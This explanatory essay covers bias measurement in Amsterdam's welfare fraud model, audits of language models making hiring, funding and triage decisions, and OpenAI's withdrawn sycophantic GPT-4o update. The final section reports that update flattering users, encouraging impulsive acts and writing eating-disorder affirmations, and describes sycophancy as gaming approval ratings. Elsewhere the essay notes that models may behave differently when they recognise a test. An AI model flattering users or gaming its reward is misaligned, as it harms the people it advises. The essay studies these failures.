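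Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result for risk scores the same year. Unless the two groups reoffend at the same rate or the predictions are perfect, a score calibrated in both groups will have a different average between the groups for reoffenders, for non-reoffenders, or for both.

Any two of Chouldechova's three rates can still be equal across groups. A tool could satisfy both ProPublica and Northpointe if it caught a smaller share of the reoffenders in the group with the higher base rate, though people might not want such a tool.

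Lighthouse Reports goes further than the theorem when it says that reducing bias by one definition will always increase it by another. The theorem rules out exact equality on all three rates, but gaps can shrink together. Suppose Amsterdam had found better information about Dutch applicants, and the model caught 50 more problem applications per 1,000 at the cost of nine more false alarms:

| | Dutch, original model | Dutch, with better information | Non-Dutch, unchanged |
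|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.6% | 40.5% | 53.0% |
| False positive share | 13.7% | 14.6% | 17.7% |
| False discovery rate | 39.6% | 36.0% | 33.3% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 27.5% | 43.9% |
| True positive rate | 44.4% | 55.1% | 59.2% |

Every gap between the groups is smaller in the second column than in the first, but none disappears. Developers face a stricter trade-off when they can no longer make the model more accurate and can only change whom it flags.

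The metric Amsterdam chose, the false positive share, is not one of the three in Chouldechova's theorem, and it can be equalised alongside some other metrics. If the model flagged 300 of every 1,000 people in each group and was wrong about 120 of them, the share flagged, the false positive share and the false discovery rate would all be equal across groups, but the false positive rate would differ. Among people whose applications were in order, the model would wrongly flag 120 of 530 Dutch applicants (23%) and 120 of 403 non-Dutch applicants (30%). With these base rates, equalising the false positive share leaves non-Dutch applicants who have done nothing wrong at a higher risk of being flagged.

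All of this depends on labels that the city considered subjective. Suppose problems were really equally common in both groups, at 47%, and caseworkers had wrongly found fault with 127 of every 1,000 non-Dutch applicants. If the model flagged those 127 as often as it flagged others with the same label, about 75 flags counted as correct would be wrong. The share of non-Dutch applicants wrongly flagged would then be about 25%, not 18%. Nobody knows whether this happened, and it can't be calculated from the labels alone.

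### Reweighting the training data

In 2022, the city ran the original model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts then re-examined the applications it had flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality about 30% more often than Dutch nationals, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women.

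Unusually, the city measured its caseworkers in the same way. They had the opposite tendency, wrongly flagging Dutch nationals and women more often.

To correct the model, the developers reweighted the training data, so that some past cases counted for more than others. In a common version of this method, each case gets a weight equal to the number of such cases one would expect if group and label were unrelated, divided by the actual number. For example, with 100 past cases from each group:

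| Past cases | Actual number | Expected number | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, investigation-worthy | 40 | 50 | 1.25 |
| Western, not investigation-worthy | 60 | 50 | 0.83 |
| Non-Western, investigation-worthy | 60 | 50 | 0.83 |
| Non-Western, not investigation-worthy | 40 | 50 | 1.25 |

After weighting, half of each group counts as worth investigating, so the model is less likely to raise the scores of people with features more common among non-Western applicants. Amsterdam adjusted its weights toward this balance.

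In tests, the method largely did what the city wanted. Western and non-Western applicants now had almost the same false positive share, and so did Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. The model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers in internal testing. In its register entry, the city said the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

Other gaps remained or grew. The bias against men, which the developers had not tried to correct, persisted. The gap in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants widened substantially, as might be expected, since the original model was already wrong more often about the Dutch applicants it flagged, and shifting flags towards them would tend to add weaker cases. Full-time parents had been more likely than other applicants to be wrongly flagged, and reweighting increased that difference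 too. The city missed this increase because its bias analysis had not considered whether applicants had children.

Weerts objects more generally that such corrections equalise a number without regard to why it was unequal. Errors may differ between groups because the model has too little data on one of them, because caseworkers labelled people unfairly, or because one group makes more mistakes on its forms, perhaps because fewer of its members are fluent in Dutch. More data would help with the first problem, better labels with the second and clearer forms with the third, but reweighting treats all three alike. If the labels are unfair, reweighting also cannot identify which applicants caseworkers misjudged, so it may spare the wrong people.

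### The live pilot

From June to August 2023, the city used the reweighted model to screen nearly 1,600 incoming applications, and flagged applicants now faced real investigations. The city had announced in the register that the pilot would run from April to July.

The model wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than non-Dutch applicants. In most comparisons, the groups that had fared better in the first test now fared worse. The model also led to more investigations, although its main purpose was to reduce them, and it was barely better than caseworkers at finding applications that merited investigation.

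Accounts differ on what caseworkers did during the pilot. According to the Pulitzer Center story, a person reviewed each application alongside the model. Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the old screening, so the city could no longer compare the two directly. If Lighthouse Reports is right, the city would have known much less about errors in the applications the model did not flag. The city could still have measured the false positive share, which does not depend on those applications, but any false positive rate from the pilot would be less reliable.

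### What could explain the reversal

The evidence is strongest for a problem with the threshold, but that mainly explains why the model flagged too many applicants. More than half of the training cases were investigation-worthy, so the model greatly overestimated how often problems occur among ordinary applicants. In the pilot, its false positives increased relative to its false negatives, as one would expect if the threshold was too low.

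A lower base rate can greatly increase the share of flags that are wrong. With the original model's true and false positive rates for Dutch applicants, 40% of flags are wrong if 47% of applications merit investigation. If only 7% did, the model would correctly flag about 31 of every 1,000 applicants and wrongly flag about 240, so 89% of flags would be wrong. The pilot's results were much better than that, since its flags were right about as often as those of caseworkers. The 7% figure is the share that caseworkers flagged, which may differ from the share that merited investigation.

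Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could easily have fixed the excess flags by raising the threshold, but considers the reversed bias harder to explain. A different threshold can change the gap between groups if their scores are distributed differently. The city could test this without new investigations by using the pilot's scores to recalculate the false positive share at several higher thresholds.

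The applicants may also have changed. The first test used applications from 2021 and early 2022, and the training data came from people whom the city had already chosen to investigate. A weight that balances two groups in one set of cases may not balance them in another. Suppose that mostly non-Dutch applicants had several past addresses in the training data, but that this was equally common among Dutch applicants in summer 2023. A model that relied on this feature would then flag more Dutch people than expected from the tests. The city would have to compare the two sets of applicants feature by feature to check for this.

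Chance may also have played a part, since 1,600 applications is a small number for comparing rare events. If half of the applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 of 800 men and 98 of 800 women, the rate for women would be about 22% higher. But the z-statistic, calculated as in the pymetrics study, would be only 1.43, below the usual threshold of 1.96. With groups of this size, a 22% difference would be statistically significant only if the model wrongly flagged at least about 18% of men. Lighthouse Reports' account of the pilot does not give a margin of error. The increase in flags is unlikely to be due to chance, however, and a gap that is not statistically significant may still be real.

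The labels may also have changed between the first test and the pilot. Enforcement staff decided whether each flag was right, and their decisions affected real applicants only in the pilot. If they became more willing to confirm a suspicion about a non-Dutch applicant, the model's false positives in that group would fall even though it flagged the same people. The pilot's bias ran in the same direction as the caseworkers', against women and Dutch nationals, which suggests that staff judgements may have played a part. But the first test also relied on human judgements and found the reverse, so a constant bias among staff cannot fully explain the results. The city could have had two officers independently judge a sample of cases, without knowing the applicants' nationality, and measured how often they disagreed.

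The available data therefore suggest that the threshold was too low for ordinary applicants, but do not establish why the bias reversed. Several of these causes may have contributed. Unless the city knew which ones had, retraining the model on the pilot's results might have just moved the bias again.

### Objections that no fairness score could answer

The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project, but the Participation Council, a 15-member committee that includes benefit recipients and their advocates, opposed it. The council first heard about Smart Check in autumn 2021. Its members persuaded the city to use fewer variables and to drop age, but stopped taking part after six months. In March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and "should be discontinued". It argued that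 screening everyone was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

Open Research Amsterdam, a city platform, lists the project as an example of citizen participation and credits the council with "valuable input", but the listing omits that the council wanted the project stopped.

A fairness score could not have resolved the council's complaint. Groups can have equal false positive shares at 2% or at 20%, and the shares can become equal because the model wrongly flags more people in the group that was better off. The score also doesn't show whether catching a given number of faulty applications justifies investigating a given number of innocent people. Dutch equality law requires that judgement. Weerts explains that being selected for a check counts as a disadvantage even if no penalty follows. If a method disadvantages a protected group, the authority has to show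 that it serves a legitimate aim, works, and does no more harm than necessary. A model that barely outperforms caseworkers would be hard to defend on those grounds, so Smart Check's poor accuracy was also a fairness problem.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city, objected that equal results for migrants as a whole could hide unfairness to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain postcodes. Auditors can partly address this by testing such combinations, but with 1,600 applications the groups soon become too small to yield reliable figures.

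He objected mainly to the system's purpose. He doubted that a city should judge people by predictions based on other people's past behaviour, and asked why it did not build an algorithm to find residents who were entitled to benefits but had not applied. Henk Kroon, who assists welfare recipients, worried that officials would hide behind the system and that errors would be harder to correct. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Participation Council, and other advocates thought the city should focus on the cost of living, the endless paperwork and its own distrust of claimants.

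Officials may also misjudge how claimants feel about such systems. Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025) reports surveys of more than 3,200 people in the US and UK, who chose between waiting longer for a human decision on benefits and getting a faster one from an AI with a higher risk of wrongful rejection. Benefit recipients were more reluctant than non-recipients to accept the AI. Non-recipients overestimated recipients' trust in it, even when the researchers paid them for accurate guesses. A right to appeal to a human official increased trust only slightly.

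### Whether stopping was a success

In late November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, told the city council that he was ending the pilot. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". The city estimates it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, would have liked about another year to refine the model, but accepted that the city could not say for certain that it was not discriminating.

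The measurements arguably worked. The city tested the model on live applications with the same metric it had used beforehand, found that the earlier result did not hold, and stopped using the model after a few months. If it had relied on the earlier, successful test, it would have kept using the model. The metric could not show why the result had changed, but the city did not need to know that to decide to stop.

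The public register entry for Smart Check, last changed in September 2025, marks the system as out of use. It still lists equal treatment and better selection among the system's advantages, and does not include the pilot's results.

Stopping also meant returning to the caseworkers, whose screening the city had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, calls this "a bit like no decision". Van der Vliet agrees that the old process discriminates and says the council had always maintained this. The city could keep measuring its caseworkers' false positive share without an algorithm, since investigators already record which suspicions prove unfounded. It has promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but postponed it several times.

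## Bias audits of language models that make decisions about people

An auditor may measure bias correctly, but in a different system from the one that later makes the decisions. Organisations that use large language models to screen job applicants or assess patients usually rent them from a provider such as OpenAI or Google, which can update or withdraw a model after an auditor has tested it. Amsterdam, by contrast, built its own welfare model, so no outside company could change it between the test and the pilot. Some developers also combine several models into a team, which may be more or less biased than the individual models.

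### How a paired-case audit works

The usual method adapts the housing tests of the civil rights era. The auditor takes a case, such as a CV or a patient's notes, and makes copies that differ only in the person's name or in a label such as "Black" or "female". Text is easy to change in this way, unlike pymetrics' games, which people had to play. A language model can give different answers to the same question, so the auditor submits each copy repeatedly and compares the results.

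The simplest score is the gap between the average outputs. Auditors often divide it by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the outputs vary, to get Cohen's d. If a model offers €100,000 on average under one name and €90,000 under another, and the standard deviation is €50,000, d is 10,000 ÷ 50,000 = 0.2, which researchers conventionally call a small effect. Another score is the flip rate, the share of pairs in which changing the word changes the decision. If 10% of decisions flip, half in each direction, the average gap may still be zero.

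### Biased wording and unequal allocation

Researchers distinguish harms of representation, such as stereotypes in a model's writing, from harms of allocation, in which a group unfairly loses out on jobs, money or care. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) notes that there are established ways to evaluate harms of representation, but that harms of allocation have lacked standard benchmarks.

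Tests of wording are a poor substitute for testing decisions. *Bias in Language Models* (2025) compared three standard bias measures, based on which word a model predicts next, with bias in longer texts such as bedtime stories and language exercises, and found no significant correlation. The short tests and the longer texts identified the same model as least biased no more often than chance. If these measures cannot predict bias in a model's stories, there is little reason to trust them to predict bias in its hiring decisions.

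Auditing the scores a model gives to candidates is more relevant, but Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025), in *Do Prevalent Bias Metrics Capture Allocational Harms from LLMs?*, found that common ways of comparing those scores can also fail to predict who gets selected. They tested ten models on two tasks. In the first, they asked each model whether candidates for four jobs were a good fit based on their CVs, and used the probability it gave to "Yes" as the score. Each simulated pool had eight candidates, one for each combination of two sexes and four racial or ethnic groups, and the highest scorers were selected. In the second task, the models graded English essays by native speakers and by learners from ten Asian countries and territories.

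The researchers then calculated how closely each bias metric tracked the actual gaps in selection, where a correlation of 1 is perfect and 0 means no relation:

| Metric | CVs: gap among all candidates | CVs: gap among qualified candidates | Essays: gap among all candidates | Essays: gap among qualified candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in average scores | 0.13 | −0.02 | 0.89 | 0.70 |
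| Earth mover's distance | −0.09 | −0.06 | 0.86 | 0.48 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | −0.19 | 0.48 | 0.79 | −0.19 |
| Rank-biserial correlation | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.89 |

The second and third metrics measure how differently two groups' scores are distributed. These metrics and the difference in averages often ranked more biased models as fairer in the CV task. They did better on essays, probably because the essay scores were spread more evenly, while the CV scores were skewed and had more extreme values.

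The rank-biserial correlation, which Cyberey and colleagues recommend, compares every candidate in one group with every candidate in the other. It is the share of pairs in which the first group's candidate scores higher, minus the share in which the second group's does. Suppose a model gives everyone in group A a score of 0.90. In group B, it gives nine out of ten people 0.91 and the tenth 0.81. Both groups average 0.90, so comparing averages shows no bias. But an employer choosing the higher scorer from one candidate in each group would pick group B's nine times out of ten, and the rank-biserial correlation for group A is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8.

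The recommended metric had an advantage in this test because the simulated employers selected candidates by rank. An employer who accepted everyone scoring above 0.85 would take all of group A and only 90% of group B, so the same metric would indicate bias in the wrong direction. Auditors using this metric, like those using New York's scoring rates, have to know how the employer will use the scores.

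### Why audits of the same models disagree

Some earlier paired audits found that language models favour women and ethnic minorities, while others found the reverse, even for the same models. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) shows that the format of the audit can produce this disagreement. Fourteen models assessed requests for help with medical bills, rent or education, in which names signalled the claimant's race and sex. When the models rated one request at a time from 1 to 5, Black claimants scored 0.09 points higher than white claimants, and Hispanic and Asian claimants also scored slightly higher. When the models ranked several requests together, Asian claimants placed 0.067 ranks lower than white claimants, and there was no clear difference between Black and white claimants.

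In a third task, the models divided $10,000 among claimants. When the requests were identical except for names that signalled race, the typical model always split the money equally. Lukk also disguised the test by giving each claimant a different story, balancing names across stories so that the effect of race could still be calculated. In the disguised test, equal splits fell to 2%, and the average gap between white claimants and other groups rose from $36 to $121.

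The models may have recognised the obvious test or learned from similar tests in their training data. But an equal split is also the right answer when two people have the same need. Some of the increase may be noise, since Lukk averaged the size of each model's gap regardless of its direction, and random variation between stories would raise that average. The gaps were also small compared with the effect of the stories. Claimants whose problems had an outside cause received $469 more than those whose problems came from their own choices.

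A model's explanation can also omit the bias. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), which looked for biases that models do not mention in their reasoning, found that five of seven models favoured women in a hiring test. The shifts were only 3–5%, but they could affect tens of thousands of decisions if employers used the models widely.

### The same investment audit a year later

Facchini's audit of startup investment decisions provides the most direct evidence on how long such results last. It covered models from five providers (OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek, Mistral and, from 2026, Anthropic). The founder in each pitch had one of 36 names, chosen to signal sex and one of six origins, and a degree from one of six universities. Three universities were elite (Harvard, Oxford and Tsinghua), and three were less prestigious and in the same countries. The audit ran each of the 216 combinations 25 times,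 for a total of 5,400 calls per model and pitch.

| Round | Models | Pitches | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 4 | 1 | 21,600 |
| September 2026 | 6 | 1 | 32,400 |
| October 2026 | 6 | 6 | 194,400 |

The total was 248,400 calls over 13 months. On the original pitch, every model favoured graduates of elite universities in every round. In October, this preference was statistically significant in 33 of the 36 combinations of model and pitch, and the three exceptions all involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The preference is not necessarily unfair, since investors may learn something useful from a degree. Facchini chose this preference because it was large enough to track over time.

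GPT-4.1 was the only original model that Facchini could retest under the same name. The name included a release date, which is supposed to identify a fixed version, and the prompts were identical down to the byte. The model gave elite graduates €16,950 more on average in 2025 and €12,966 more in 2026. The advantage for founders with French names over those with white American names fell from an effect size (d) of 0.30 to zero.

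Facchini tested nine such effects together and found that the overall pattern had changed (p = 0.005). In tests that treated the founders' names as a sample, no single effect changed significantly after correction for multiple testing. The 2025 responses also lack a record of which model produced them, so they are attributed to GPT-4.1 based on the saved code.

### Retired models and their successors

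For each of the four original models, Facchini also tested the successor its provider offered in September 2026. Facchini tested the OpenAI models on the same day, and the other successors a year after the originals. Refusals to invest count as zero in the amounts.

| Original and successor | Extra money for elite graduates | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol | €12,966, then €24,987 | 0.37, then 0.34 |
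| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash | €32,141, then €21,051 | 0.42, then 0.41 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | €31,421, then €75,055 | 0.24, then 0.77 |
| Mistral Large 2411 and Mistral Large 2512 | €24,084, then €19,691 | 0.23, then 0.51 |

The pattern across all nine effects differed significantly in every pair, but the change in the elite advantage was significant after correction only for DeepSeek. For OpenAI and Mistral, the gap in euros and d moved in opposite directions. Mistral's gap shrank in euros, but its d more than doubled because the new model's offers varied much less. An auditor could report an improvement or a deterioration, depending on which measure they used.

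DeepSeek's bias shifted from how much money founders received toward which founders received any. The old model funded elite graduates 7 percentage points more often than others, and the new one funded them 33 points more often. Among founders who received money, however, the extra amount that went to elite graduates fell from €30,435 to €9,403. An auditor who tracked only the size of investments would have reported that the bias had fallen by more than two thirds.

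### How much notice providers give

Facchini also read the providers' policies and contracts. No contract guaranteed that a particular model would stay the same. The notice periods appeared in documentation that the companies can edit at any time:

| Company | Stated notice before withdrawing a model | What happened to the models in the study |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months' notice for GPT-4.1 |
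| Mistral | 6 months | 3 months' notice for Mistral Large 2411 |
| Google | None for stable versions | About 3.5 months' notice for Gemini 2.0 Flash |
| Together AI, which hosted the DeepSeek models | 2 to 3 weeks | Withdrew DeepSeek V3.1 from its standard service in May 2026 |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Claude Fable 5.1 still available |

OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but the company gave no reason for GPT-4.1. New York accepts a bias audit for a full year, and Facchini objects that none of these notice periods is that long. The gap alone is not a serious problem, because each round of the investment audit took only a day or two and an employer could test a replacement within three months.

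Model changes without advance warning are harder to deal with. In October 2026, Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. It disclosed this in a changelog, but a customer who kept using the old model name would not have learned of it from the model's responses.

### Whether audit evidence expires

An audit of a retired model does not describe its replacement, but it is harder to tell whether an audit still applies to a model that has kept its name. For *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) sent the same request 11,600 times over two months to the dated version of GPT-4.1 that Facchini had tested. With each answer, OpenAI returned a code meant to identify the configuration that produced it. There were 163 different codes, and the most common accounted for only 8.4% of answers. But a new code can reflect a hardware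 or software change that has no effect on decisions, so these results do not show that the model's biases changed with each new code.

In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) looked for changes in model output by sending short prompts every hour to 189 model services and recording the probabilities each model assigned to possible next words. At six of the ten providers, they detected between 0.8 and 2.2 changes per service per year. The method can detect changes too small to matter for an audit.

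Facchini ran a third round five weeks after the second. GPT-4.1's elite advantage was almost the same, which supports the view that the change over the previous year was real. But Claude Fable 5.1's advantage rose from a d of 0.71 to 0.88 under the same name and settings. Facchini repeated each model only once and cannot say whether Claude changed or whether its results normally vary this much. If they do, the first result was less reliable than its narrow margin of error suggested, rather than out of date.

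How long audit evidence stays valid also depends on what the auditor concluded from it. GPT-4.1 favoured elite graduates in 2025 and still did in 2026, and a separate test ruled out a change of 0.2 or more in the size of that effect (d). The conclusion that the model favoured founders with French names no longer held by 2026. If a regulator sets a numerical limit, even a small change can turn a pass into a failure.

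### Emergency patients and teams of models

Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Disparity Laundering*, tested whether discussion among several models removes bias. They used 120 emergency cases based on real hospital records and changed only the description of the patient's race, for example from "a 47-year-old White male" to "a 47-year-old Black male". Each team consisted of five copies of one model. The copies answered separately, then read one another's answers and revised their own over two rounds. The model then combined the five answers into one decision, including a triage level from 1 (most urgent) to 5.

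Pairing each of five models with each of four arrangements for who could read whose answers produced 20 teams, and each team handled all the cases three times. In 57 of the 60 runs, the Black versions of the patients received more urgent triage on average than the white versions. In the other three there was no difference.

The gaps were small, averaging 0.019 to 0.069 of a triage level depending on the team. By comparison, the teams' decisions differed from the hospital's recorded level by an average of 0.7 to 1.0 levels. One team of Llama models made different decisions in 14 of 360 pairs, always treating the Black version as more urgent. The gaps ran in the same direction across teams, which is stronger evidence of bias than any single gap.

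Several common checks would not have revealed the disparity. The teams were about equally accurate for both versions, and each decision looked reasonable on its own. Wang and colleagues also had two of the models explain their answers, and none of the 1,983 explanations for differing decisions mentioned race. The researchers call this "disparity laundering", because the team's agreement makes an unequal allocation look neutral.

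### What the direction means for harm

The health risk score led to less help for Black patients than for equally ill white patients, while these teams gave the Black version of a patient higher priority. Wang and colleagues argue that giving a patient higher priority because of race is still harmful, since urgent care is limited and unnecessary tests and admissions carry their own risks. In a crowded emergency department, moving one patient forward can delay another with the same symptoms.

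The experiment shows that the label influenced the decision, but not that anyone would have been harmed. The teams were research systems that treated no patients, and the study did not follow what happened after triage. The higher priority also may not have been a mistake in every case. The models tended to underestimate urgency, so in four of the five the shift brought decisions for the Black version slightly closer to the hospital's. The hospital's triage levels are only a proxy for how urgently those patients needed care.

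### Why testing each model can miss a team's bias

Discussion cancels errors only if they point in different directions. If all five members lean the same way, agreement preserves the bias, and the way a team combines its answers can change its size. Suppose five models vote independently on whether a patient is urgent:

| Chance that one model votes "urgent", for two versions of a patient | Gap for one model | Chance that the majority votes "urgent" | Gap for the team |
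|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 50% | 10 points | 68% and 50% | 18 points |
| 90% and 80% | 10 points | 99% and 94% | 5 points |

Voting nearly doubles the gap in borderline cases and halves it in clearer ones, although the individual models are equally biased in both kinds of case. Real teams of models are harder to predict because each model also receives the other models' answers, which a test of that model alone leaves out.

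*Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems* (Madigan, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2025) reports that bias sometimes rose and sometimes fell when three different models worked as a team to predict people's incomes. The paper measures bias as the difference in accuracy between predictions for men and for women. Three models with gaps of 0.109, 0.108 and 0.115 produced a team with a gap of 0.133 or 0.136, depending on how they discussed the cases. Another team had a smaller gap than any of its members. The test used only 488 people, so a change in a few predictions could account for differences of this size.

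Across all their teams, Madigan and colleagues found that the accuracy gap typically fell slightly, but some measures of bias rose as much as tenfold. Such large relative increases are easier to get when the original bias is close to zero. *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found more bias in the whole system than in its individual members, but the members had been deliberately prompted to be biased, so the result is weaker evidence about ordinary teams.

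Wang and colleagues' results on race do not fully support their claim that existing audits "can certify the parts but never the committed decision". Before any discussion, changing the race label from white to Black changed 6–11% of triage decisions, mostly towards greater urgency for the Black version. A paired audit of each model would therefore have predicted the direction of every team's bias, but not its size.

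In the better example, one model showed no sex bias when tested alone. During a team discussion, the gap between the sexes in its recommendations for scans changed in ten cases, each time towards male patients. This shows that discussion can create a bias, but the shift had disappeared by the final decision, so the example does not show that the bias affected the care the team recommended.

### Keeping the audit tied to the system in use

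The cheapest defence is for an organisation to record, for every decision, the date, the exact prompt, the model it requested and the model that the provider says answered. Facchini could rule out a changed prompt only because the files from 2025 had survived. But these records depend on what providers disclose, and OpenAI is phasing out the configuration code that Ristea and Mavroudis studied. They suggest that providers run models on secure hardware that signs each answer with proof of the configuration that produced it. This would require expensive changes and the providers' cooperation. An organisation that runs a downloadable model on its own computers avoids most of the problem, because it decides when the model changes.

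The organisation also needs a rule for when to repeat the audit. Facchini recommends repeating it whenever a provider announces a withdrawal, redirects a model or changes its version code. With 163 codes in two months, auditing after every code change would mean auditing constantly. Monitoring the model's output is more practical. Chauvin and colleagues estimate that hourly checks of one service cost about $0.14 a year, though only 23% of the services they could reach on one large marketplace returned the probabilities these checks need. When the monitor detects a change, the organisation could run a small paired test first and repeat the full audit only if the results differ.

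An audit should cover the whole system. An employer can take real applications, swap the names, send both versions through every step and compare who reaches the shortlist. This would capture the effects of discussion between models and of the employer's actual cut-off. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026), which audited recruitment software and found small biases linked to names, also recommends testing on real applicant data and repeating the test after updates. It warns that its results, from 572 English-language CVs, do not certify any model as fair.

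Auditors also need to test the whole team to find out whether a remedy works. Wang and colleagues tried telling the model to ignore race in the final step and, separately, removing race from that step's input. Neither changed any team's gap by more than about 0.02 of a level, because the earlier answers already reflected the bias. Asking every member to correct its own bias made the gap larger in 17 of the 20 teams. Removing the race label before the first step eliminated the gap by design, without reducing accuracy. But in real records, other details can still reveal a patient's race, and a test that changes only the label would not detect their influence.

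## The GPT-4o update that passed its tests and was withdrawn

In April 2025, OpenAI tested an update to ChatGPT as a complete system, partly on real users, and the results looked good. Within days of the release, the company concluded that the chatbot had become excessively agreeable, a behaviour researchers call sycophancy, and restored the previous version. None of the launch tests had measured sycophancy, and the users in the trial had liked the new version.

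According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes an example from Bloomberg in which a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness, and it wrote them.

### How the update passed

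The update changed GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first post on the episode. OpenAI updates a model by training it on examples of good answers and then using reinforcement learning, in which several reward signals score the model's answers. The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

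A new reward can change which answer wins even if the old ones stay the same. OpenAI's posts do not give the weights it used, but invented numbers can illustrate the effect:

| | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Score from the main reward | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Score from user approval | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Total if approval has a weight of 10% | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| Total if approval has a weight of 50% | 0.70 | 0.75 |

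With these numbers, training would favour flattery once approval made up more than 40% of the total. The update also changed how the model used memory and added fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI suspects that the combination caused the problem. It believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

OpenAI checked the update in four ways before launch:

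| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations on stored test cases | Maths, coding, chat performance, personality and usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | OpenAI mentions no failure |
| A/B test with a small number of users | Thumbs ratings, preferences between answers, and usage | Users seemed to like the update |
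| Hands-on testing by experts | How the model felt to use | Some testers thought it seemed slightly off |

The update's metrics were good, but a few testers were uneasy about it. OpenAI launched it because of the positive signals from users, and later described this as "the wrong call". The decision is easier to criticise in hindsight, since the testers had no measurement of how serious the problem was and some were mainly worried about tone and style.

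The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday, early usage and user feedback had made the problem clear. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives, to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours.

### User approval as a proxy

A thumbs-up shows that a user liked an answer, which is only a proxy for whether it helped. It is often a good proxy, and OpenAI says a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But people who ask for advice about their own conduct may prefer to hear that they are right. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as exploiting quirks in human evaluators instead of improving the answers, which makes it a form of gaming the metric.

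The A/B test was badly suited to catching this because it relied on thumbs ratings and similar signs of approval, which favoured the same quality that the new reward had strengthened. The update could therefore score well on both the reward and the test even if it made ChatGPT's advice worse.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that users can approve more of responses that benefit them less. The 11 models it tested endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models took the writer's side 51% of the time, though a Reddit vote is only a proxy for who was right.

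The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the US. Some participants imagined being in a dispute and read either a sycophantic reply or a more critical one. Others discussed a conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic chatbot.

| Experiment | Participants | Effect of sycophancy on belief that they were right | Effect on willingness to repair the relationship |
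|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with a warm or neutral tone | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined dispute, with a reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +25% | −10% |

Participants still trusted the sycophantic models more and were more willing to use them again. In the 2025 version of the paper, Cheng and colleagues report that people rated the quality of sycophantic answers about 9% higher. A company that chose between these chatbots by user ratings would have chosen the one that made people less willing to apologise. The experiments measured intentions after a single interaction, so they do not show whether anyone's relationships suffered.

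A warm tone had no significant effect on people's judgements or their willingness to make amends. The OpenAI testers who focused on tone may therefore have been checking the wrong feature.

In its first post, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help reduce flattery that users tire of. But if ChatGPT persuades a user that a friend was to blame for a quarrel, the user may stay satisfied for months.

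### A principle without a metric

OpenAI already discouraged sycophancy in its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, and staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o. The company was also researching mirroring and emotional reliance, but had not made that work part of the launch process.

A launch test would have needed a definition of sycophancy. Earlier research mostly measured whether a model agrees with explicit claims, such as "Nice is the capital of France". Cheng and colleagues point out that this approach misses an important kind of flattery. If a user writes "I think I did something wrong", a reply that they did what was right for them both contradicts and flatters them.

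Their own metric is the action endorsement rate:

answers that explicitly affirm the user's action ÷ answers that explicitly affirm it or decline to

The rate leaves out answers that take no clear position, so it can miss subtler encouragement, such as practical help with a bad plan. For the 3,027 general advice questions, only 885 of the typical model's answers counted. However, the researchers found similar results when they included implicit affirmation.

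### Harms that are cumulative or rare

The live-chat experiment lasted eight turns, but some people talk to ChatGPT for much longer. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) acknowledges that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. ChatGPT might correctly refer someone to a crisis line when they first mention suicide, but give an answer that violates its safeguards many messages later.

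Small risks also add up when the safeguards do not weaken. Suppose each reply has an independent 0.1% chance of being unsafe. A test of single replies would give a score of 99.9%, but the chance of at least one unsafe reply in a conversation with 200 replies is:

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 18%

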